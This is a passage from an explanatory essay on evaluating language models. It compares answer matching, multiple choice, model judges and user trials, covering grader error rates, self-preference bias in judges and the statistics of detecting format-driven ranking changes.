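The matcher is prompted to check only whether the answer covers everything in the reference, not whether it is correct. The answer can use other words or be more specific, so "Labrador" matches the reference "dog", but "dog" wouldn't match the reference "Labrador". CRAFT-MD's grader followed the opposite rule, accepting the answer "lymphoma" when the reference was "Hodgkin's lymphoma" but not the reverse. Two evaluators who both use answer matching can therefore grade the same answer differently.

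To match "the Thai place" with "Lotus" in the dinner conversation, the matcher would need the information that Lotus is a Thai restaurant. The evaluator would therefore have to supply the conversation or a fuller reference answer.

An answer such as "Lotus, or maybe Roma" is also hard to score, because it contains the reference answer without committing to it. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether models could raise their scores by listing several answers. The grader in *SanSi* (2026) labels such answers "hedged" and counts them as wrong. When the researchers reworded the grader's instructions, 97.4% of 500 answers kept their original label.

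A response can also contain the reference answer by luck. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026) describes five responses to one question in which a model reported finding nothing relevant, then gave general advice that happened to include the reference answer. A matcher applying the rule literally would accept all five.

The matcher rejects correct answers when the reference is out of date. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) addresses this by giving the grader a note with retrieved evidence. Questions about a fixed conversation mostly avoid the problem because its facts don't change.

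The alternative to matching is an unreferenced judge, a model that grades an answer without a reference answer. It has to work out whether the answer is right, which can be almost as hard as answering the question. If the judge overlooks that Ben left the room, it will reject "Lotus", but a matcher that overlooks the same thing can still accept it because it can compare the answer with the reference.

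### Scott's π and agreement with the truth

The share of verdicts on which a grader is right can be misleading. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, a grader that accepts everything will be right 70% of the time. Chandak and colleagues therefore use Scott's π, which corrects for agreement by chance:

π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_e = ((p + q) / 2)² + (1 − (p + q) / 2)²

Here P_o is the share of answers on which the grader's verdict is correct, p is the share of answers that are truly correct, and q is the share that the grader accepts. P_e is the agreement expected if both sets of verdicts were random and each accepted answers at the average of p and q. Perfect agreement gives a π of 1. For the grader that accepts everything, p = 0.7 and q = 1, so P_e = 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745 and π = (0.70 − 0.745) / 0.255 = −0.18.

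Many other studies use Cohen's κ, in which chance agreement is computed from p and q separately. This grader's κ would be 0. Chandak and colleagues prefer π because, for a given level of observed agreement, κ rises as the grader's acceptance rate moves away from the true rate.

The first comparison of methods used the hardest problems in MATH, where a program can check the final formula to determine whether an answer is correct. Qwen2.5-7B generated the answers.

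| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Matching by DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Matching by Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as an unreferenced judge | 0.72 |
| Model accepts or rejects each option separately | 0.43 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Comparing probabilities of unseen options | 0.07 |

DeepSeek-V3 appears in two roles, and the reference answer alone raised its agreement from 0.72 to 0.98. A model about 400 times smaller did almost as well when it also had a reference.

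The 0.26 for multiple choice mostly reflects correct choices that the model couldn't reproduce in writing, not errors in recording the letters it chose. The method in the fourth row gave about the same overall accuracy as matching (50% compared with 52%), but its π was only 0.43 because many of its individual verdicts were wrong.

MATH answers are easy to match because they are short formulas. For MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, two of the researchers graded about 800 free answers per test by hand. Small Qwen3 matchers agreed with a human grader almost as well as the other human did, and larger DeepSeek and Llama matchers did equally well. Judges that were not given a reference answer did worse. When DeepSeek-V3 and o4-mini served as judges, they accepted a wrong answer in more than 80% of their errors.

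The human graders also relied on the reference answers, since few people could grade such varied questions without them. As with CRAFT-MD's dermatologists, their agreement with the matcher doesn't show that every answer it rejected was wrong. Restricting the test to questions with one correct answer reduces the risk of rejecting correct answers.

That restriction removed more than half of the questions overall, but only 36% of those in GPQA Diamond. In a test about conversations, it would keep "Where does Ben think the dinner will be?" but might remove "Why does Owen mention the peanuts?"

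### What grading costs

Chandak and colleagues compared the total cost of answer matching and multiple choice across 17 models and two benchmarks. Although matching requires a second model, it cost no more than multiple choice when DeepSeek-V3 did the matching, and could cost less with the smaller Llama 4 Scout. Most of the cost came from the tested models' output, and every model wrote more when given options. The models typically solved the problem first, then tried again or went through the options one by one if their answer wasn't listed.

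This comparison covers only computing costs, not the time people spent selecting suitable questions and checking the matcher, which was about five minutes per question on GPQA Diamond. Multiple choice would also be much cheaper if the evaluator used the models' probabilities for each answer letter instead of having them write responses. Matching costs more when the matcher has to process a long conversation with every answer rather than a single exam question.

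### How grading errors can reverse a ranking

A grader can make two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If a model's true accuracy is p, then

observed score = sensitivity × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p)

Suppose the grader accepts 95% of correct answers from each of two models. Model A answers 60% of questions correctly, and the grader accepts 5% of its wrong answers. Model B answers 55% correctly but writes more convincingly, so the grader accepts 20% of its wrong answers.

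- A's observed score = 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.59
- B's observed score = 0.95 × 0.55 + 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.61

B now scores higher, although A is better. If both models had a false-positive rate of 5%, A would still lead, by 4.5 points instead of 5. B overtakes A once B's false-positive rate exceeds 15%.

A routine check could easily miss this. With equal numbers of answers from A and B, the grader would be right about 92% of the time and its π would be about 0.83. The evaluator has to calculate error rates separately for each model to find the problem.

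Once the rates are known, the formula can be solved for the true accuracy:

p = (observed score − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

But estimating the rates takes a lot of hand grading. If people checked 100 of B's wrong answers and found that the grader had accepted 20, the 95% margin of error on that rate would be about 8 points. B's corrected score could then be from about 50% to 59%, which is too wide a range to tell how far B is behind A.

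Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured how a judge's false-positive rate varies with which model's output it is grading. They divided each judge's rate on its own output by its average rate on the output of unrelated models. If B were the judge in the example and A an unrelated model, the ratio would be 0.20 / 0.05 = 4.

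The researchers used tasks where a program can check the answers. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the judge had to decide whether code would pass each test. GPT-5's ratio was about 20 even though 97% of its verdicts were right, so a very accurate judge can still strongly favor itself when it makes mistakes. The preference mostly remained when the researchers compared answers of similar difficulty, which helps account for the possibility that GPT-5's mistakes were harder to spot because it is a better programmer. On simple instructions such as "no commas", most ratios were slightly above 1, and only two of the 12 judges showed a statistically significant preference for their own output.

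### Grading replies that have many good versions

Since Maya's next turn has no single reference answer, an evaluator could compare it with a larger set of references. In *Asking the Right Questions* (2025), models listed what a doctor should include when consulting a specialist, and o3 compared their items with an expert's list. Clinicians fully agreed with 94.1% of o3's matches, up from 77.1% before the researchers improved the prompt. This method measures how much of the expert's list a model covered, so it can't give credit for a good item the expert left out. *MedQA-CS*'s bank of questions has the same weakness.

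A rubric, like the lists of requirements in *Hy-MultiTurn*, allows more variety in the replies. A reply can meet the requirement "Tells Ben that the restaurant has changed" in any wording, and the grader only has to answer yes or no, which in this case is easier than comparing the reply with a reference. But the grade can be no better than the rubric, since a reply can meet every listed requirement and still be rude.

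A narrower method checks only for a specific contradiction, such as the conflict between "See you at Lotus" and the new booking. *Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2023) lists flagging self-contradictions among the desirable properties of a dialogue metric, but there is little evidence on how well such checks agree with human judgments. One discouraging result comes from Molfese and colleagues, who altered 1,000 replies so that the final answer contradicted the reasoning. The larger version of xFinder marked only 1.9% of them as invalid, although its developers had trained it to recognize invalid replies. Contradiction checks also miss omissions, such as "See you at seven!", which doesn't mention the change of restaurant.

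The remaining option is to have people rate the replies, or to have a model imitate their ratings. Several recent studies measured how closely model judges agree with people on dialogue, in very different settings:

- *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) tests spoken conversations, with requirements written for each item.
- *ToolTurns* (2026) tests assistants that use software tools while talking to a user.
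- *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) does the same for assistants that write code.
- *MultiTalk* (2026) covers spoken conversations among several people.
- *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) has models write the next turn of everyday conversations.
- Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*, report on a competition to predict how students rated chatbots they had talked to.

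| Study | What the judge assessed | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *Audio MultiChallenge* | Specific requirements | κ of 0.77 to 0.87 |
| *ToolTurns* | Whether the task succeeded | κ of 0.68 |
| *ToolTurns* | Five aspects of dialogue quality | Weighted κ of 0.53 |
| *Dialogue SWE-Bench* | Naturalness | Weighted κ of 0.70 |
| *Dialogue SWE-Bench* | Coherence | Weighted κ of 0.51 |
| *MultiTalk* | Quality in three groups of measures | Rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.89 |
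| *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* | Intention and style | Correlations of 0.34 and 0.35 |
| Mendonça and colleagues | Ten qualities of a conversation | Average rank correlation of 0.17 |

Weighted κ gives partial credit for ratings that are close but not identical. It isn't directly comparable with a correlation, and the studies also used different judges, but judges mostly agreed with people more closely on specific requirements than on general qualities such as style. *MultiTalk* is the main exception, though its 100 samples came from five systems, and a high correlation would have been easier to reach if those systems differed widely in quality.

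The 0.17 is not as bad as it looks, partly because the competition allowed only models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. The best entry was the organizers' own baseline, a simple prompt for Llama 3 8B. Students also rated qualities such as whether the chatbot had "genuine empathy", which another person reading the transcript might find hard to predict. The ratings were incomplete too. According to *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting* (2025), only 54 of the 185 development conversations had ratings for all ten qualities.

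In another respect, 0.17 overstates how well the baseline matched the students' judgments. The organizers averaged the absolute values of the correlations, so predicting the opposite of what students thought also raised a metric's score. With the signs restored, the baseline's average falls to about 0.12. All the automatic metrics also ranked one chatbot, Mistral, much higher than the students did.

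Modest agreement on single conversations can be enough to rank systems. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench*, the judge's weighted κ for coherence was only 0.51, but it correctly ordered 84.3% of the system pairs that people had rated significantly differently. For naturalness, it ordered all such pairs correctly. Random errors partly cancel out over the 30 dialogues per system, but a consistent preference for one system, like the one for Mistral, does not.

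Dialogue quality ratings may also be the wrong basis for ranking models. In *ToolTurns*, the correlation between models' rubric scores and how often they completed the user's task was only 0.23.

People aren't a perfect standard either. In *Watson & Holmes* (2026), two human graders gave free answers about detective cases the same grade 88.6% of the time. An automatic grader matched people 85% to 87% of the time with three different prompts, so its agreement with people has little room to improve. Lyu and colleagues cite evidence that human raters often prefer longer and more fluent answers, even when those answers contain factual errors. Human ratings are most useful for catching problems that no one thought to put in a rubric, such as Hugging Face's chatbot asking too many questions in ConvAI2.

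### What judges favor

Model judges also prefer longer answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews earlier work in which judges favored long answers and certain emotional tones, and in which the order of two replies affected their choices. An evaluator can reduce the effect of order by running each comparison twice with the replies swapped. Length is harder to correct for, because a longer reply may be better. For example, "We've moved it to Roma because of Owen's sister, still at seven" is longer than "It's at Roma now" and more helpful to Ben.

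The same difficulty arises when a judge prefers its own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that simple comparisons can confuse bias with real differences in quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) avoids this by comparing how a judge ranks its own answer to a medical question with how outside judges rank the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. Removing the rubric didn't weaken the effect. Hiding which model wrote each answer didn't help either, since revealing the names slightly reduced the bias.

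Pombal and colleagues found similar biases on HealthBench, where judges check replies in medical chats against requirements that people wrote. Many of these requirements have no objectively correct verdict, so the researchers used the majority vote of five judges as the reference. Compared with how they scored other models, GPT-5 gave its own replies between 4 and 5 extra points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B gave its own almost 11. The two Llama models did not clearly favor their own replies. A 5-point bonus would be enough to hide A's true lead over B in the earlier example.

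Self-preference was stronger for requirements about communication than for those about accuracy. In the dinner example, a judge would probably be fairer about whether its own reply names Roma than about whether the tone is considerate. Self-preference was also stronger for negative requirements, which describe something the reply should not do. In a separate test on simple instructions, it was considerably worse when judges chose between two replies than when they checked requirements. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias in that test but did not eliminate it.

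Answer matching may be less vulnerable because it requires less judgment. Chandak and colleagues found no sign that their three matching models favored their own answers, but they didn't test answers designed to fool the matcher.

Judges also differ in strictness, even with a detailed rubric. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared models with teaching assistants who had graded 56 student projects out of 100 points. On average, GPT-6 Sol's marks were 48 points lower than the assistants', Claude Opus 5.5's were 41 points lower, and Claude Haiku 4.5's were only 6 points lower. The projects weren't conversations, and the models had less information than the assistants and a slightly different rubric. Opus's marks correlated most strongly with the assistants' (0.74) and Haiku's least (0.46), so Opus was a better guide than Haiku to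 which projects were stronger, even though it would have failed many students whom the assistants passed.

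## Choosing a format for an evaluation

Before choosing a format, an evaluator has to decide what claim the score should support. Suppose a company is building an app that helps friends plan evenings out and wants a model that can handle conversations like the one about the dinner. The company might want to know whether a model understands who has heard what, which of two models is better, or whether the app's users will turn up at the right restaurant.

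| Claim | Cheapest test that can support it |
|---|---|
| The model understands the conversation | Multiple choice, with free answers to a sample of the questions |
| Model A is better than model B | Multiple choice, if a sample in both formats shows that A stays ahead; otherwise free answers or generated replies |
| People can rely on the model | Conversations with the people who will use it |

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 53.4% came with evidence that they measured what their designers intended. They recommend defining an ability precisely and measuring its parts separately. The app should get one score for understanding that Ben missed the change of restaurant and another for deciding to tell him, because an average could hide a failure in either.

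### When multiple choice is the right format

Balepur and colleagues (ACL 2025) think multiple choice suits tests of comprehension and of "validation" (checking or comparing answers). The comprehension question "Where does Ben think the dinner will be?" suits the format because it has one right answer and few likely wrong ones. Systems that pick replies from an approved collection or grade other models do validation in actual use.

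A multiple-choice score can mislead even in a test of comprehension. Balepur and colleagues cite research in which people's multiple-choice scores on a passage correlated with what they already knew about its subject. Prior knowledge could help someone answer questions about a conversation on mortgages, but it would be little help with an invented conversation about a dinner, since nobody knows about Maya's booking beforehand.

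Multiple choice works poorly when several answers are defensible. In one commonsense question, Ash retakes a failed test and does better, and the model must choose whether Ash feels relieved, accomplished or proud. The correct answer is listed as "accomplished", but people rated another option as more plausible. A conversational question such as "What should Maya say next?" can easily have the same problem.

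A developer who tests a new version of a model every night may also prefer multiple choice, since a sudden drop in score is a useful warning whatever its cause. A rise is less informative because it may appear only when the model is given answer options, as Mistral 7B's did in CRAFT-MD's conversations.

### Repair or replacement

Balepur and colleagues would keep multiple choice for these purposes and repair it with methods from educational testing. One method is negative marking. With k options, a wrong answer costs 1/(k − 1) points, and declining to answer costs nothing. If a model answers everything, its score is the same as under the usual correction for chance, so the only real change is that the model can decline. This doesn't remove the benefit of partial knowledge. A model that has narrowed four options down to Lotus and Roma still expects to gain from guessing:

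½ × 1 − ½ × ⅓ = ⅓

Elimination scoring handles this case better. The model crosses out the options it is confident are wrong, and can earn partial credit for rejecting Owen's house even if it can't identify the right answer. Schools rarely use such methods, partly because they make students anxious, but Balepur and colleagues don't consider that a reason to avoid them with LLMs.

They also recommend contrast sets, pairs of items with the same options but different right answers. In one version of the dinner conversation, Ben is out of the room when Maya moves the booking, and in the other he is present. A model that looks only at the options can't tell the versions apart, so it can't reliably get both right.

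To find faulty questions, they suggest item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. If only one model out of twenty answers a question correctly, the question may be hard or its answer key may be wrong. A wrong key is more likely if that model is the weakest of the twenty, and the method takes this into account. It needs results from many models, so it is more useful to the designer of a public benchmark than to a company choosing between two models.

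These repairs can stop the options from giving away the answer on their own, but the model can still check both Lotus and Roma against the conversation. Claude Opus 5.5 gained 58 points on HopToM when it was given options. If that gain came from narrowing the answer to a few places, better distractors would probably not have removed it.

Chandak and colleagues would replace multiple choice with answer matching wherever a question allows it. In response to the suggestion of abandoning multiple choice, Balepur and colleagues argue that the alternative they consider, having people or models judge replies to typical user requests, is hard to extend to every subject, hard to reproduce and easy to game. These are fair objections to open-ended judging, but they are weak objections to answer matching because it compares replies with reference answers.

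The two groups agree about much of this. Balepur and colleagues also propose dropping the options and comparing a short answer with the key, which they call constructed response. The groups differ mainly over questions that have no single short answer. For these, Balepur and colleagues suggest having the model choose an option and explain its choice. A grader could then give some credit to the answer that Ben expects to eat at Roma because Owen probably texted him. But someone has to grade the explanation, so the test is no longer as easy to score, and Balepur and colleagues themselves warn that models write convincing explanations for wrong answers.

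### What people ask chatbots to do

Balepur and colleagues also argue that tests should resemble the requests people make. They add the shares of requests for evaluation (4.3%) and comparison (2.9%) to estimate that at most 7.2% of requests involve validation. The data come from *The Shifted and The Overlooked* (2023), for which Ouyang, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the tasks in 94,145 conversations, some of which were parts of longer ones. Raman and colleagues later described the 7.2% as the share of multiple-choice-style queries and credited it to Ouyang and colleagues.

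The true share of multiple-choice requests is probably much lower. In one evaluation request that Ouyang and colleagues print, a user wants a resume scored out of 100, with an explanation. The sample may also be unusual because it contains only conversations that people chose to share through a browser extension.

Newer data cover more typical users. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in a representative sample that practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* divides messages by purpose. In 49%, users asked for information or advice, and in 40% they wanted ChatGPT to produce something or carry out a task. Most of the rest expressed views or feelings. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), people are more than twice as likely to give ChatGPT tasks at work as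 outside it.

None of these categories isolates requests to choose among given answers, so they can't provide a newer figure to replace the 7.2%. They suggest that a test of a general chatbot should include requests to produce something, such as a message to the group, as well as questions. A company should check its own logs where it can. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, leaves out corporate accounts and the coding tool Codex, so it probably underrepresents business and technical use.

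Multiple choice can still be a good test even though multiple-choice requests are rare in the usage data. People seldom read eye charts outside an optician's office, but the charts predict whether they can read road signs. Because the requests are rare, the value of a multiple-choice score depends on how well it predicts a model's performance on other tasks.

Free generation doesn't guarantee realism either. *RealSWE* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify 718 coding requests from real users and 1,229 problems from two well-known coding benchmarks. Of the real requests, 88% contained very little information (e.g. "Server crashes on empty input, fix it"), compared with 7% of the benchmark problems. Models write their own code in these benchmarks, so the answer format was already realistic, but the questions were not.

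### Tests with the intended users

de Vries and colleagues think research on language interfaces should start with the people who will use them. They propose four steps:

1. Find a group of people who would benefit from a language interface for some task.
2. Record them doing the task with a simulated system, in which a person translates their requests into commands for the machine.
3. Train a model on the recordings.
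4. Have people from the same group use the model, and measure how satisfied they are.

The company with the dinner app is testing an existing model, so it mainly needs the first and last steps.

Work on questions about photographs shows why it matters who writes the questions. One large dataset was partly inspired by the needs of blind people, but its questions came from sighted workers told to stump a "smart robot". When another group collected photographs and questions from blind people, 21% of the questions required reading text in the picture, and existing models struggled with them. Both datasets used free-form questions, so the format alone would not have revealed the difference.

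De Vries and colleagues also object to grading one turn at a time, and the objection applies to generated replies as much as to next-utterance selection. When each turn is graded separately, the model never has to recover from its own mistakes, just as in ConvAI2's selection test. For example, if the model wrongly replies "See you at Lotus" in a fixed transcript, Ben can't ask why Owen just mentioned Roma.

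People also ask questions that contain details they have misremembered. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, chatbots that scored 88% to 96% on well-formed questions scored only 19% to 70% when the researchers added a false detail to the question. This probably lowered most of the chatbots' scores more than removing the answer options did, which lowered scores by 11 to 22 points for the four chatbots with published losses.

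Tests with users are expensive, so de Vries and colleagues suggest starting with small, realistic test sets and training on data that is less natural. A small test is enough for some decisions. If 70 out of 100 people reach the right restaurant, the margin of error is about 9 points, so the company can conclude that the app isn't ready. But 100 people are too few to choose between two models with success rates of 92% and 95%.

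### Running a sample in both formats

Many decisions don't justify a trial with users. For these, an evaluator can run most questions as multiple choice and a random sample in both formats. The news study's 150 paired questions served roughly this purpose. For a test about conversations, the procedure could go as follows:

1. **Write questions that make sense without options.** "Where does Ben think the dinner will be?" does, but "Which of these would surprise Ben most?" doesn't. Write the reference answers, including acceptable alternatives, before any model takes the test.
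2. **Draw the sample at random** from each type of question, and give it to every model in both formats, in separate sessions. Keep the instructions about reasoning the same, and record how much each model writes, because a model may reason more in one format than in the other.
3. **Have people check the grader** on accepted and rejected answers from every model, without knowing which model wrote them. They should also check that the script recorded the right letters.
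4. **Report both formats**, with the number of questions, the margins of error and the grader's error rates for each model.

Existing multiple-choice questions are harder to use in a free-generation test than new questions. Raman and colleagues automatically removed questions that contained phrases such as "Which of the following", or that didn't end in a period or question mark. This cut MMLU-Pro from 12,032 questions to 7,130. They also had to check for answers that their grading program couldn't handle.

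The statistics in the last step are easy to skip. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

### Testing for a changed ranking

Suppose the sample has 300 questions, and model A leads model B by 6 points with options but trails it by 6 points without them. To find out whether the format really affected the comparison, the evaluator calculates a difference of differences for each question:

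d = (A with options − B with options) − (A without options − B without options)

Each answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. For each question, d is model A's score minus model B's with answer options, minus the same difference without them. If neither model's result depends on the format, d is 0. If only A is right with options and only B is right without them, d is 2. The average of d over all the questions is the shift in A's lead between the formats. Here A leads by 6 points with options and trails by 6 without them, so the shift is 6 − (−6) = 12 points.

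Suppose d has a standard deviation of 0.8. Then

standard error = 0.8 / √300 = 0.046, or 4.6 points

The shift is therefore 12 / 4.6 = 2.6 standard errors. If the format made no difference to A's lead, chance would produce a shift this large in either direction only about 1% of the time. The 95% interval for the shift runs from about 3 to 21 points. Blind guessing can't explain the reversal, because with four options it would only shrink B's 6-point lead to 4.5 points.

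This is good evidence that the format changed the gap between the models, but weaker evidence that it reversed their order. A reversal requires A to be truly ahead with options and B to be truly ahead without them, and each measured lead is only 6 points. If A's advantage varies equally in both formats, and its advantage on a question in one format is unrelated to its advantage in the other, each lead has a standard error of 3.3 points. That puts each lead 1.8 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The models may, for example, be level with options while B is well ahead without them. On the same assumptions, the evaluator would need about 700 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true 6-point lead in either format.

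The calculation also treats the questions as independent. If the sample has 100 conversations with three questions each, and the values of d within a conversation have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6. The standard error rises to 5.8 points, and the shift falls to 2.1 standard errors. Using 300 different conversations avoids this but requires writing more of them.

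An evaluator who compares ten models has 45 pairs, and some will show large shifts by chance. The evaluator can name the pair of interest in advance. Otherwise, a cautious threshold for the largest shift would be about 3.3 standard errors.

The format may still matter even if the measured shift isn't statistically significant. With 100 questions, the margin of error in this example would be about 16 points, so the test could easily miss a 12-point shift. Before relying on options for the remaining questions, the evaluator should look at the whole interval. If A leads by 15 points with options and the estimated shift is 2 points, give or take 9, then even the largest shift in that interval, 11 points, would leave A ahead without options. If A leads by only 5 points, the sample is too small to justify using multiple choice alone.

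### Compromises between the formats

One way to keep some of the convenience of multiple choice is to show the model the options only after it has reasoned, though this doesn't work for most reasoning models. Raman and colleagues recommend reporting the reasoning and the final choice separately.

Another compromise is the constrained short answer. The evaluator adds "Reply with the name of one restaurant" to the question about Ben, and a script can grade the result. Short free responses are already common, appearing in 38.5% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review. However, the instruction narrows the possible answers to restaurants. The conversation mentions only two, so a model that guesses between them will be right half the time, even though it has seen no options.

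The evaluator can lower that chance by asking where each of the three friends thinks the dinner will be. Random guessing between Lotus and Roma would then get all three right only one time in eight. As with FANToM's lists, though, a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong.

Strict answer formats can also cause failures unrelated to understanding. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the required format separately and allowing retries. For the dinner test, the evaluator could first ask for the name of the restaurant Maya originally booked. A model that answers with a paragraph has a formatting problem, and its other answers need a grader that accepts looser formatting.

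For the dinner app, the most useful compromise may be to have the model write Maya's next turn and check it for one required inference. The grader decides only whether the reply lets Ben know that the dinner is no longer at Lotus. Writing the turn is close to what the app would have to do, and checking for one inference takes less work than rating the whole reply.

To guard against lucky replies, the evaluator can add the version in which Ben hears Maya move the booking. The pair then counts as correct only if the model tells Ben that the booking has changed in the first version and doesn't treat the change as news in the second. "See you at Roma" would be fine in the second version, but "Ben, we've had to change the restaurant" would not.

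If the model fails, asking it in a separate session what Ben believes can help distinguish a failure of understanding from a failure to act. The company would want to fix either one, since Ben ends up at the wrong restaurant in both cases.
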